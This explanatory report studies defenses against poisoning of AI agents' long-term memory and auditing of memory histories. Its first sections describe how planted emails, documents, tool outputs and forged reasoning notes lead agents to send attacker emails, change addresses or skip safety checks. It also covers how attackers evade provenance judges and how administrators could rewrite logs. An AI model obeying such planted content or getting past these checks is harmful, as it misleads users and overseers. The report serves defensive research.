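The attacks in this test followed a fixed script, with no language model involved, and the test gave identical results in all 1,000 runs. The test shows that the parts of the design work together as intended. It doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a real agent, or what an attacker would try after a failure.

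In this test, the full design also gave every retrieved entry a weight of 1, the simplest option, so its good results don't depend on a judge's estimates. But the judge in the chain experiment was a script, so the paper contains no evidence of how well a real judge would recognize the sources of a summary.

A smaller test used real models. In one session, the agent summarized an outside document, and in the next it retrieved only the summary. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither sent it. GPT-5.2 never sent it, with or without a defense. The samples are small, and even GPT-5.3-codex's results with MemLineage are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 16%.

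Ouyang and Hou also placed the gate in AgentDojo and ran six combinations of a banking task and an attack. In the default setting, they used the benchmark's ordinary planted instructions. In the deliberately vulnerable setting, they told the agent to treat records in a tool's output as trusted instructions, and planted text that looked like a payment command.

| Setting | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
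|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None, or signatures only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Default | Refuse the action | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Default | Replace the suspicious detail | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Vulnerable | None, or signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Vulnerable | Refuse the action | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Vulnerable | Remove the entry and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Vulnerable | Replace the suspicious detail | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

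The difference between one success and none in the default setting could easily be chance. The difference in the vulnerable setting is too large for that, but few operators would tell an agent to obey whatever its tools return, as that setting does. Each AgentDojo task also takes place in a single session, so the tasks test the gate more than the long-term record of ancestry.

The numbers of completed tasks also call for some caution. To replace a false recipient, the gate needs the correct one, and in these tests it got the bill details from the benchmark's answers. A real company would have to connect its invoices or contact list and label them as trusted. For refusing the action in the default setting, the paper reports four completed tasks in the results but two in the discussion.

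*Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that the attack success rate doesn't show whether a defense blocks too much. In a scripted test with 13 legitimate actions, the agent's input mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that refused every sensitive action when the input was mixed blocked all 13. MemLineage checked each detail separately and allowed 9, none of which used the attacker's values.

The software takes about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight retrieved ones. A call to a language model takes hundreds of times as long, and these figures exclude the judge, which adds a model call to every write. Producing an inclusion proof took 18 times as long for 256 entries as for 16. The prototype probably recomputes the whole tree for each proof, since the tree's height, which is the paper's explanation, only doubles between those sizes. If so, a proof for 10,000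 entries would take around 12 milliseconds, unless the developers store the intermediate hashes.

### How an attacker could break the chain

Ouyang and Hou also describe three ways for an attacker who knows the design to get around it. The attacker can get the agent to write an entry without recording its untrusted parent, mix the untrusted text with so much trusted material that the judge gives it a low weight, or rely on a long chain of summaries. All three worked under the default settings when the threshold was 0.30.

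Stricter settings stopped them. The software then blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, counts every link with a weight above zero, and uses a lower threshold for long chains. However, it also blocks action on a reminder that the user dictated directly, because that entry has no parents either, and the user would have to confirm the action again.

The judge is a weak point because it has to read the attacker's text. MemLineage passes that text to the judge as quoted data, instructs the judge not to follow instructions in it, and limits the judge to the first 2,000 characters of each of at most twenty entries. The character limit may help an attacker. If a summary draws on a passage near the end of a long document, the judge doesn't receive the passage and may give the document a low weight. The software also assigns a low weight if the judge is unavailable. The paper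 describes this as the safe choice, but under its own rule a low weight means trust, unless the threshold is even lower.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) criticizes the whole approach. Louck built a simplified defense modeled on MemLineage and tested it with eight language models. Laundering attacks succeeded in 68% of cases without the defense and in 47% with it. In a closer look at three models, attacks succeeded in 78% of cases when they went through the agent's own summaries and in 74% when a trusted tool returned the attacker's text. When Louck made the defense distrust every entry of unclear origin, it stopped the attacks through summaries, but those through tools succeeded as often as before. The stricter defense also blocked every legitimate action based on information of unclear origin.

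The result for summaries is not entirely fair to the original design, because Louck's model assumes that the link disappears when the agent rewrites the text. Giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1 would keep the link. The criticism does apply if the software uses a judge or fails to record a parent.

The problem with tools is harder to answer. Suppose the pharmacy's agent looks up wholesalers in a database that the company trusts, but wholesalers can edit their own entries. A false bank account arrives from a trusted tool, and memory contains no untrusted entry to link it to. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that attackers can influence a tool's output and describe it as semi-trusted, but their four trust levels don't include that category. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found the same weakness in another defense. Attacks through a trusted tool succeeded every time, and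 stopped only when the software carried the text's untrusted origin along with it.

Louck proposes that the software permanently set an entry's authority when it first stores the entry, according to the channel it came through. Summaries and tool outputs inherit the lowest trust of anything that went into them. Untrusted information can lead to a sensitive action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action. No attack in the main tests got past this rule, and it allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. But the software has to identify each channel correctly, and somebody has to notice, for example, that wholesalers can edit a database. When Louck let the attacker control two of the confirming sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

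### Rewriting both the memory and the log

MemLineage assumes that no attacker controls the computer on which the agent runs. That computer holds the memory store, the log and its root, and usually the signing keys. An administrator with full access could change the customer's delivery address, sign the entry again, recompute the hashes and replace the stored root of 64 with 72. Every signature and inclusion proof in the false history would then be valid.

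To detect this, someone outside the administrator's control needs a copy of the old root. The pharmacy could send the root to an outside party every hour, which is called external anchoring. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists timestamping services, public logs and shared ledgers as places it could be sent. According to the paper, a log kept only in the operator's own systems may make tampering visible, but auditors still have to trust the operator. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees in this way on a very large scale.

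The root also changes whenever the agent adds an entry, so an auditor must be able to tell whether entries were only added or old ones were also changed. Suppose the pharmacy adds a fifth entry with the leaf 40. The new root is 7 × 64 + 3 × 40 = 568, which gives 68. The auditor, who has kept the old root of 64, needs only the number 40 to confirm this. If the administrator had changed the address in the meantime, the new root would be 7 × 72 + 3 × 40 = 624, which gives 24 and would not match the auditor's 68. This check is called a consistency proof, and for most larger logs it needs several hashes. Auditors should also compare their roots with each other, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different people.

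With hourly anchoring, an administrator still has up to an hour to alter a new entry without anyone noticing. An old root can reveal that the history has changed, but it can't restore the original text. It also can't show that the log is complete. If the pharmacy's background process had never sent the August merge to the log, the published roots would look normal. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors its records on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

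An older method limits what an intruder can do even between two anchoring times. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a similar recording system, traces it to the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. After each entry, the software computes a new key from the old one with a one-way function and deletes the old key. An intruder who steals the current key can't compute earlier keys from it, and so can't forge earlier entries. The method doesn't protect against an operator who kept a copy of the first key.

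### Signed notes about things that never happened

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that works because a false statement can carry a valid signature. The attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory and adds false notes to the agent's record of its own reasoning, such as a claim that the agent has already validated a source. The agent reads the note and skips that safety step. MemLineage's threat model excludes such attacks because it assumes that no attacker controls a registered writer's key.

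In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how well signatures protect against these notes. When they worded the notes inconspicuously, the attack succeeded in 99% of trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and in 44% with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These rates were almost the same as without any defense.

Their own defense, published in August, ignores the notes. It keeps a separate ledger of the safety steps that the software has actually carried out. Only the code that performs these steps can write to the ledger. Each event *i* contains the action *a*, its subject *x*, its position *s* and a code *m*, which the software computes with a secret key *k* from these three items and the previous event's code:

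*m*ᵢ = HMAC*ₖ*(*a*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ₋₁)

HMAC uses a hash function and a secret key to compute a code for each event, so nobody without the key can produce a valid code. Changing an event makes its code wrong, and removing an event from the middle breaks the link to the next. An attacker could delete the most recent events without breaking the chain, but this would only make the agent repeat some checks.

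Suppose a planted note in the pharmacy's memory claims that the agent has already checked a customer for allergies, and the agent decides to skip the check. The software verifies the ledger and looks for an allergy check on that customer. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise, the software performs the check.

None of the 480 attack trials per model succeeded against this defense, and the defense never stopped an agent from skipping a step the agent had actually performed. Attempts to forge an event without the key or to reuse one from another subject also failed. These results follow largely from the design, because ordinary code, not the language model, makes the final decision. A much simpler rule, to perform every safety step every time, also stopped all attacks, but the ledger lets the agent avoid repeating work. Checking a ledger took 1.5 milliseconds for 1,000 events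 and 150 milliseconds for 100,000, because the software verified the whole chain each time.

The work has not been peer reviewed, and the defense covers only the decisions that developers connect to it. Its events also never expire, as Rahman and Kim point out. Suppose the agent checks the customer for allergies on 1 March and finds none on file, and the customer mentions a penicillin allergy on 3 March. On 9 June the ledger still contains the genuine check from 1 March, so the agent may skip a new one and order the amoxicillin. The events also have no field for the result, so a check that found a problem would apparently count as much as one that found nothing.

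Many memories aren't about the agent's own actions. The ledger can show that the agent ran an allergy check, but the allergy clinic would have to confirm whether the customer is allergic to penicillin.

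## Version history in Anthropic's hosted memory stores

MemLineage is a research prototype, but developers can already rent a memory store that keeps a history of its changes. Anthropic has offered one in public beta since April 2026 as part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises a detailed audit log, rollback, and a way to trace what an agent learned and where it came from. The available information about these features comes from Anthropic's own documentation. There seems to be no published outside test of the version history, for example of whether it ever misses a change.

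### Files and versions

Memory entries in this service are text files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer attaches a memory store to a session, and the store appears to the agent as a folder. The agent opens and edits the files with its ordinary file tools. Finding memories this way requires no embeddings, so changing the embedding model can't make an entry unreachable, although the agent can still overlook a file.

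Every change to a file creates a version containing the file's complete text at that point. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of writer that a version can record: an agent's session, a person, an API key and a service account (an identity for a program). If the MemoryTrap script had overwritten files in a hosted store, the change would presumably have created a version that recorded the session, not the script, as the writer.

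### Repairing one entry

Suppose the area manager's assistant keeps its contacts in such a store, with one file for Anna Keller. On 12 March the manager typed Anna's office address into the file. On 4 May the assistant read the planted email and replaced that address with the attacker's. It also copied Anna's private phone number, which the attacker had included to make the email look genuine. On 15 June Anna asks where her contract drafts are, and an investigator repairs the file:

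1. List all versions of the file. There are two.
2. Find the writer of the newer one. It is the session of 4 May, and that session's transcript contains the email.
3. Open the older version and read the office address.
4. Write the old text back into the file. The service has no restore command, so this is an ordinary edit and creates another version.
5. Redact the version of 4 May to remove the phone number. The service won't redact the current version of a file, so the investigator has to restore the address first.

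The history then looks like this:

| Date | Change | Writer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Created | The manager | Anna's office address |
| 4 May | Modified | The session that went through the inbox | Empty; redacted by the investigator on 15 June |
| 15 June | Modified | The investigator's API key | Anna's office address |

According to Anthropic's *Redact a Memory Version*, redaction removes the text, its size, its hash and the file's path. The date, the writer and the kind of change stay, so the result is much like a tombstone. Agents can't redact versions. An investigator who needs the false address as evidence should export the version before redacting it.

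Redaction also leaves other copies in place. The transcript of 4 May still contains the email with the phone number, and transcripts stay until someone deletes them. If the company deletes this one, it also loses the record linking the false address to the email.

### Two writers and one file

The assistant may edit the file while the investigator is repairing it. For example, the investigator opens the file at 10:00, and at 10:01 the assistant adds that Anna is on leave until 22 June. If the investigator then saves the old text, the note about her leave disappears from the file and remains only in the version history.

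To prevent this, the investigator can send the hash of the text they read along with the new text. The service rejects the edit if that hash differs from the hash of the file's current text. After a rejection, the investigator reads the file again and keeps the note.

The guide describes this optional check for edits made through the API. Anthropic's announcement says several agents can work in one store without overwriting each other, but the guide doesn't explain what happens when two agents save the same file at once. The check also doesn't prevent false content, because an agent that has just read Anna's file can supply the right hash and still save the wrong address.

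A developer can attach a store as read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's attempts to write to it. Agents have write access by default, however. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned that planted instructions could therefore lead an agent to write malicious content into a store, and that later sessions would read it as trusted memory.

A session can have up to eight stores, so the manager's assistant could have had a read-only store for contacts and a writable one for notes. With that setup, the email could not have changed Anna's file. The assistant might still have written the false address in its notes, but it could have compared that address with the correct one in the contacts.

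### What a version leaves out

Anthropic's *메모리 버전 목록 조회*, a reference page in English under a Korean title, lists all the fields in a memory version. Each version contains identifiers for the version, the file and the store, the time, the kind of change, the path, the text, its size and hash, the writer, and details of any redaction. It has no field for the source document, the earlier entries the text was based on, or the model that wrote it.

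The announcement's claim that developers can trace where a memory came from therefore depends on the session transcript. In Anna's case, the investigator can search the transcript for the address. If the assistant had read sixty emails and then reworded a claim from one of them, the investigator would have to work out which email it came from.

Tracing the later effects of the false address is harder. It led the assistant to write an entry about Anna's "outside account" after the session of 18 May had used the address. The service can list everything a given session wrote, but the investigator first has to know which sessions read Anna's file. Reads appear in each session's event log as ordinary tool calls, and the guide describes no way to list every session that read a file. The investigator would have to search the transcripts of every session that had access to the store.

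The recorded writer also doesn't always identify the person responsible for a change. When an agent makes a change, the version records its session but not the API key that started the session. Anthropic's reference page says this shows who made the change, not who is ultimately responsible. If several developers share a key, the key doesn't show which of them used it. Since August 2026, developers have been able to create personal keys tied to one person's account, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

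Anthropic calls the versions immutable, but its guide and reference pages mention no signatures, Merkle tree or external anchoring, so customers have to trust the company on this. A customer who regularly exports the hashes could at least detect later changes to the versions those hashes cover.

### Thirty days

Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after it was written and may delete it after that. If the file still exists, its recent versions are kept regardless of age, but the guide doesn't specify how many versions count as recent. When Anna complains on 15 June, the false version is 42 days old and the original is 95 days old. Both probably still exist, because the file has changed only once since its creation. If the address had been in a notes file that the assistant edits every day, about forty versions would have followed the one from 4 May, and that version might be gone.

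Deleting a file ends the exemption. In the amoxicillin case, the allergy warning was 170 days old when the August merge replaced it. Suppose the agent had instead kept the warning in its own file, then on 20 August deleted that file and wrote a new one about mild side effects. The only version with the warning would already have been well over 30 days old, so by the guide's wording, Anthropic would have had no obligation to keep it. The version that recorded the deletion would have been protected only until 19 September, so an auditor arriving in October might not find it either.

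Deleting a store also deletes all its files and versions, whatever their age. Archiving a store makes it permanently read-only, and developers can no longer attach it to new sessions.

Anthropic advises customers who need a longer history to export the versions. They would have to do this at least every 30 days, and before an agent deletes an old file. Since nobody knows in advance what an agent will delete, a nightly export is safer than a monthly one.

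### Dreaming

Agents write their notes one session at a time, so duplicates and contradictions build up. Anthropic's feature for cleaning them up, called dreaming, is still a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer chooses a memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. A language model then reorganizes a copy of the store by merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding lessons from the session transcripts. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours and leaves the original store unchanged.

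Suppose the pharmacy's delivery lesson goes through a dream on 15 April and loses its sentence about refrigerated parcels. Both stores exist, so an employee can compare them file by file before any agent uses the new one. The employee may not notice the missing sentence because the shorter lesson also sounds sensible, so the pharmacy can also run the same test deliveries, including one with insulin, using each store. This test is worth the trouble because there is evidence that repeated consolidation can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

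If nobody notices the mistake for a week, the pharmacy can still attach the old store to all new sessions, provided it hasn't archived that store. Sessions already running keep the store they started with. What the agents learned that week is in the new store, so somebody has to copy the useful parts back to the old one.

Anthropic's record of a dream contains much of what an auditor would need to explain a consolidation. It lists the model, the developer's instructions, the input store and sessions, the output store, and the times the dream was created and ended. It also identifies the session in which the dream ran, whose transcript remains available. If the pharmacy had switched to a cheaper model on 10 April, the auditor could see the change by comparing dream records from before and after that date.

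The only instructions in the record are those the developer added, and there is no field for the version of Anthropic's own dreaming software. If Anthropic changed how dreaming merges entries, the records before and after would look the same. The record also doesn't link each new file to the old files it came from, so an auditor has to reconstruct those links from the transcript.

The input is also hard to reconstruct later. The record names the input store but not the versions of its files, and agents can keep writing to that store after the dream. An auditor would have to work out from the version history what the store contained on 15 April, possibly after some versions have expired. The pharmacy can avoid most of this problem by archiving the old store as soon as it switches to the new one, but to go back it would then have to copy the old files into a fresh store. Anthropic's guide suggests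 either archiving or deleting the original at that point, but deleting it would destroy both the history and the files to copy.

### The same history in Google's Memory Bank

The revisions that Google's Memory Bank saves differ from Anthropic's versions on most of the points that matter in an investigation.

| | Anthropic's memory stores | Google's Memory Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of a change | Session, person, API key or service account | Not in the revision |
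| Source | Through the session transcript | Optional label |
| History of an existing entry | 30 days; recent versions longer | 365 days by default |
| History of a deleted entry | 30 days from the writing of each version | At most 48 hours from the deletion |
| Rollback | Write the old text back | A single command |
| Removing text from one old version | Redaction | No method in the reference |
| Consolidation | In a separate store (dreaming) | In the existing store |
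| Switching the history off | No option in the guide | For one request or for all |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists the fields of a revision, which don't include the writer. Google Cloud also keeps separate audit logs, which its *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes as a way to find out who did what, where and when. If these logs cover changes to memories, an operator could match them with revisions by time.

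The revision doesn't record which model did the consolidating either. The code in Google Cloud's *Announcing customization features for Vertex AI Memory Bank* shows that developers choose that model and the embedding model in the settings for the whole memory. To find out later which model merged two entries, an operator has to keep a dated record of those settings.

Google's revisions contain more than Anthropic's versions in one respect, because they keep the extracted sentence as well as the merged text. In the amoxicillin case, an auditor could see whether the extraction or the merge dropped the name clarithromycin.

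Memory Bank consolidates entries in the existing store, so an operator can't inspect the result before agents start to use it. Undoing the changes is fairly easy, because Google Cloud returns a reference to the previous revision of every entry that the consolidation updated or deleted. A developer who saves these references can use them to roll the entries back.

The 48-hour limit is the greater danger, because Memory Bank can delete entries on its own when new information seems to contradict them. If the 20 August merge had deleted the allergy entry instead of updating it, the pharmacy would have had until 22 August to recover the warning. The agent ordered the amoxicillin eleven days after that. With an update, the old text would still have been recoverable in October.

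Removing personal data from the history is harder with Google. The reference lists only two methods for revisions, one to read a revision and one to list them all. To remove Anna's phone number from an old revision, the company would apparently have to delete her whole entry and create a new one, which would also end the history of her address.

Qoder, which offers similar memory stores, keeps the hash of redacted text, whereas Anthropic removes it. With the hash, an auditor can confirm that a copy from elsewhere matches the redacted text. But someone who can guess most of a short text can also use its hash to find the rest. If the text was "Anna Keller was born on" followed by a date, a laptop can hash it with each of the about 36,500 dates in a century in less than a second.

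## An Internet-Draft that sets requirements for memory records

Anthropic and Google each chose what their version histories contain, so an auditor can't expect the same fields from both. In *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, Infantado and Leroux (2026) propose requirements that any memory software could follow. They call the project PAMSPEC.

PAMSPEC is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Infantado and Leroux submitted the 51-page draft as individuals in July 2026, and they state that it isn't an IETF standard. It expires on 20 January 2027 unless they replace it. In early December 2026 there seemed to be no second version, outside implementation or published criticism. The draft mentions a sample implementation in Python but gives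 no address for it, so for now readers can judge the requirements only from the text.

Other proposals compete with this draft. A second Internet-Draft on agent memory, Jackson's *The Sovereign AI Horizontal Memory (SAIHM) Protocol* (2026), reached its fourth version in October. *Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) defines a format for moving memories between assistants. None of these has become common. In a November post on a software vendor's blog, *Agent memory needs its OpenTelemetry moment*, Thines (2026) counted four mutually incompatible memory formats in a typical programmer's setup.

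### Authoritative and derived state

Infantado and Leroux divide the contents of a memory store into two groups. Authoritative state is the memory itself: each entry's text, versions, provenance and status, and the log of changes, which they call the event ledger. Derived state is what the software computes from the memory for search, such as embeddings, keyword indexes, caches and summaries written only for retrieval.

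Software has to create a new version of an entry when it changes the entry's text, provenance or status, but not when it rebuilds an index. If the pharmacy replaces its embedding model, the penicillin entry stays at version 1 because its text and source haven't changed. An auditor who opens the entry's history finds only changes to the memory and has to look in the ledger for changes to the index.

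*Agent memory as a file format* (Paterson, 2026) makes the same separation with ordinary files. A memory consists of text pages and an optional search index, which is a separate file named after its embedding model, such as nomic-embed-text-v1.5. The file name identifies the model and version but not the input format or the number of dimensions.

Summaries are harder to classify. The draft treats a summary of conclusions and evidence as a memory entry, but a summary generated only for retrieval as derived state. The pharmacy's lesson about missed deliveries is an entry because the agent follows it. However, a developer could treat the lesson as derived state, arguing that the software can regenerate it from the delivery records at any time. A nightly process could then drop the sentence about refrigerated parcels without creating a new version.

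That argument works for embeddings, since the same model gives nearly the same numbers each time, but the puzzle experiments showed that it doesn't work for lessons written by a language model.

### What the draft requires

In the draft, words such as MUST create requirements only when they are written in capitals. The table lists the requirements that matter most for an audit, each with a case from the earlier sections.

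| Requirement | Where it would apply |
|---|---|
| Every change to an entry's text, provenance or status creates a new version and a ledger event | The August merge that replaced the allergy warning |
| Nobody silently rewrites ledger events | An administrator who changes a delivery address and its history |
| An edit based on an outdated version fails | The investigator who nearly overwrote the note about Anna Keller's leave |
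| Every embedding names its embedding space | The half-converted memory in which a search missed an allergy |
| Search results name the embedding space used | The same search, when an auditor tries to explain it |
| Software doesn't treat embeddings from incompatible spaces as comparable | Honcho, whose database doesn't record the model |
| Nobody infers compatibility merely from equal dimensions, provider, model name or distance measure | Google's two models that both produce 3,072 numbers |

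The draft forbids rewriting events but leaves hashes and signatures optional, so the rule depends on trust. Without them, an administrator could alter both an entry and its ledger event. MemLineage's log and outside copies of its root are meant to expose such changes.

The draft's rules on embedding spaces would probably make the most practical difference. They define an error, embedding_space_mismatch, for searches that use incompatible spaces. In the two-number example, the software would have reported this error when the customer asked about allergies, instead of returning the entry about phone calls.

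### How to describe an embedding space

An embedding can identify its space only if someone has described that space. The draft's space descriptor has ten fields, plus optional details about its creation.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| embedding_space_id | The identifier that each embedding refers to |
| Provider | The company or project that supplies the model |
| Model | For example, gemini-embedding-2 |
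| Model revision | The exact release |
| Dimensions | How many numbers each embedding has |
| Distance metric | For example, cosine similarity or Euclidean distance |
| Normalization | Whether the software scales each embedding to length 1 |
| Preprocessing profile | How the software prepares the text, for example by adding "title: none" |
| Embedding kind | Not explained; possibly whether the embedding represents a question or a document |
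| Canonicalization rules | Not explained; presumably how the software puts text or settings into a standard form |

This covers nearly everything that caused problems in the earlier examples, including input formats and shortened embeddings that nobody rescaled. But it has no field for an adapter, so an operator who uses one would have to record its version elsewhere.

The operator chooses the identifier, which alone determines which space an embedding belongs to. If the pharmacy starts adding "title: none" to its entries but forgets to change the identifier, old and new embeddings will appear to share a space. A hash of the whole descriptor would prevent this mistake because it would change whenever any field changed. Infantado and Leroux mention the idea but leave it for a later version.

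They also don't explain how to establish that two spaces are compatible. An operator who knows that gemini-embedding-2-preview and gemini-embedding-2 share one space could use one identifier for both, but another company might use two. Software that later combined their memories would then not compare the embeddings.

### A ledger for three entries

Suppose the pharmacy's software follows the draft. On 1 October its memory of one customer holds two entries: "The customer takes warfarin," a blood thinner, and "Phone the customer only in the morning." During the month the agent adds a delivery address, a pharmacist corrects the address, the operator replaces the embedding model, and the customer asks the pharmacy to forget the entry about phone calls.

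| No. | Date | Event | Entry and version | Details | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 Oct. | object_created | Address, version 1 | "Deliver to 14 Mill Lane"; written by the extraction process from that day's chat | Who or what wrote the entry, and from which source? |
| 2 | 5 Oct. | embedding_generated | Address, version 1 | Old space | From when could a search find it? |
| 3 | 8 Oct. | object_updated | Address, version 2 | "Deliver to 41 Mill Lane"; written by a pharmacist after a phone call | Who corrected it, and what did it say before? |
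| 4 | 8 Oct. | embedding_generated | Address, version 2 | Old space | Did the software embed the corrected text? |
| 5 | 14 Oct. | embedding_generated | Warfarin, version 1 | New space | When did the warfarin entry get its new embedding? |
| 6 | 14 Oct. | embedding_generated | Phone calls, version 1 | New space | When did the phone entry get its new embedding? |
| 7 | 14 Oct. | embedding_generated | Address, version 2 | New space | When did the address get its new embedding? |
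| 8 | 14 Oct. | index_rebuilt | None | New space | From when could searches use the new model? |
| 9 | 20 Oct. | object_deleted | Phone calls, version 2 (tombstone) | Deleted by a pharmacist at the customer's request | Did the entry exist, and why is it gone? |

The creation, correction and deletion each produced a new version. Replacing the embedding model produced four events but no new versions, so the warfarin entry is still at version 1.

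The event names come from the draft, but it doesn't list the fields of an event. The table assumes that events about embeddings identify the embedding space. If they didn't, the auditor could still find the space through the embeddings, but only until the operator deleted the old ones.

The tombstone holds only the metadata that the pharmacy's policy permits, such as the entry's identifier and the date. The draft is less clear about what happens to version 1 of the phone entry, which contains the sentence the customer wanted forgotten. Versions are immutable, but Infantado and Leroux also write that an append-only history doesn't oblige anyone to keep prohibited content. They leave the decision to the operator's policy.

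The deleted sentence's embedding may survive as well. The passages on extending deletion to indexes use "must" and "should" in lower case, so by the draft's convention they aren't binding. The draft also lists no event name for removing an embedding, so an auditor might not be able to tell from the ledger whether the software removed it.

### Whether the ledger shows what the agent retrieved

On 16 October, two days after the replacement, the customer orders ibuprofen. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, but the agent places the order without a warning. The auditor can tell from the ledger that the warfarin entry existed, that nobody had changed it and that it already had an embedding in the new space, but not whether the search returned it.

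The draft defines no ledger event for a search. Reading a single entry may create an event if the operator's policy calls for one. Search results must identify the embedding space and should include the scores, but they go to the agent's software, which can discard them.

Suppose the software leaves out entries whose similarity to the question is below 0.60. For the ibuprofen order, the warfarin entry would have scored 0.71 with the old model but scored 0.55 with the new one, so the software left it out. The auditor tries to repeat the search by restoring the texts from the version history and embedding them with the new model. The warfarin entry ranks first of the three. The cutoff is in neither the ledger nor the descriptor, so an auditor who doesn't know about it will probably conclude that the agent received the entry and ignored it.

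Infantado and Leroux are right that an embedding can't change what an entry says, but it does affect what the agent reads. An investigator may therefore need the index, which the operator could have discarded because it was supposed to be regenerable. Nobody can regenerate it once the provider has shut down the embedding model. An operator should log what each search returned, with the scores and the cutoff, rather than rely on repeating the search.

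Under the draft, software can do part of this by storing an agent's tool calls and their results as memory entries, and linking a decision to the result that informed it. If the agent looks up memories by calling a search tool, these entries could show what it found on 16 October. But the draft doesn't require anyone to store them, and the entries would leave out memories that the software adds to the model's input without a tool call.

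An entry's status also affects retrieval. By default, searches for trusted memories return only entries marked "corroborated", meaning that a person or process has found supporting evidence. This could keep an invented preference from a planted document out of the agent's input, but also a real allergy that a customer mentioned and nobody has reviewed yet. To avoid that, an operator may well accept unverified entries or mark entries as corroborated automatically. In the Hill Street case, an automatic check might have counted three copies of one customer's remark as corroboration. The ledger records each change of status, so an auditor can at least see when an entry became eligible for retrieval.

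*Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026), a separate Internet-Draft, addresses the missing record of retrieval. The software assembles the passages it will pass to the agent, then signs a record containing hashes of the request, the rules for selecting memories, each selected entry in order, and the exact text. The record also gives the number of entries left out for each of four reasons, such as policy or lack of space.

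With such a record from 16 October, the auditor could hash the stored warfarin entry, compare the result with the list and see that the software hadn't delivered the entry. If the selection rules included the cutoff and the pharmacy kept a copy of them, their hash would also confirm that the cutoff was 0.60. The record has no separate field for the embedding space, so the selection rules would have to name the embedding model too.

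A valid record shows only what the software sent out. It has fields stating that it doesn't establish whether the model used the text or whether the text led to any action. Ferro and Schrock report that their two projects independently produced identical records for a fixed example, which suggests that the format is precise enough to implement. They describe only one memory format in detail, ApertoMemory, so somebody would still have to specify how the records work with PAMSPEC.

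### Changes to consolidation rules

PAMSPEC covers the results of consolidation better than the rules behind them. When the delivery lesson lost its refrigeration condition on 15 April, PAMSPEC would have required the software to save a new version, keep the old text and record the source, so an auditor could have found and repaired the loss. But the draft defines no event for the switch to a cheaper consolidating model on 10 April, and Infantado and Leroux exclude the choice of model and the quality of extraction from its scope.

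An entry's provenance includes the activity that produced it. An operator could record the consolidating model, its instructions and the rule version there, but the draft doesn't require these details. A supplier could therefore follow the draft and still be unable to list every lesson that the cheaper model had rewritten.

Under provenance, the draft also refers to a single "transformation parent", but a merged entry has several parents. The Hill Street summary, for example, came from three entries. The software could list the others as evidence or create a separate link to each. The draft doesn't specify which, so a program that traces ancestry might miss some of the parents in another company's data.

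An operator can fill the gap under the current draft, because it lets developers define their own types of entry. The pharmacy could store each consolidation rule as an entry, so that switching models on 10 April would create a new version of the rule and a ledger event, like any other edit. The provenance of each lesson should record the exact version of the rule, because the draft's links between entries identify only the entry, not its version.

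Mozilla's *Building a Model Card for Sovereign, Measurable AI Memory* proposes a public document that describes how a memory system works and how its operator maintains it. A new dated edition after each rule change would help customers notice the change, but it wouldn't show which entries the change affected.

### What a product has to do to conform

The draft divides its requirements into eleven profiles, and a supplier can choose which ones to support. Four of them matter most for the pharmacy's ledger.

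| Profile | What the software must do | What an auditor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | Keep versions, leave tombstones, and log creation, updates, deletion and two kinds of status change | Any record of changes to embeddings |
| Ledger | Keep an append-only log that also includes operational events, such as a rebuilt index | What each search returned |
| Semantic-Query | Describe each embedding space, reject incompatible ones and name the space in search results | A stored copy of those results |
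| Evaluation | Freeze a copy of the memory and its index for repeatable tests | The state of the memory on days when nobody froze a copy |

Software that follows only the Lite profile would need to log the creation, the correction and the deletion, but not the other six events in the October ledger. An auditor looking into the ibuprofen order would see no sign that anything had changed on 14 October. Infantado and Leroux intend Lite for prototypes, single developers and embedded systems, but a supplier could truthfully advertise a larger product as conforming to it.

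The draft also contains contradictions that would affect conformance. Temporary notes start with the status "scratch". When software promotes a note to a lasting memory, it must change the note's status to "superseded", but the table of permitted status changes doesn't allow this without a policy override. One program could therefore follow the table and reject a promotion that another program, following the promotion rule, accepts.

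Infantado and Leroux name no organization to check suppliers' claims. Suppliers have to state which profiles they support, and their implementation reports should list known deviations. A customer would also have to ask whether the product logs searches and changes to consolidation rules, since none of the eleven profiles requires logging either.

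## European Union rules on logging and erasure applied to agent memory

PAMSPEC is voluntary for suppliers, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will soon require automatic logs of what AI systems do if it classes them as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have data about them erased. Neither law has rules written for agent memory, so how they apply to it is largely a matter of interpretation.

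### Which systems, and from when

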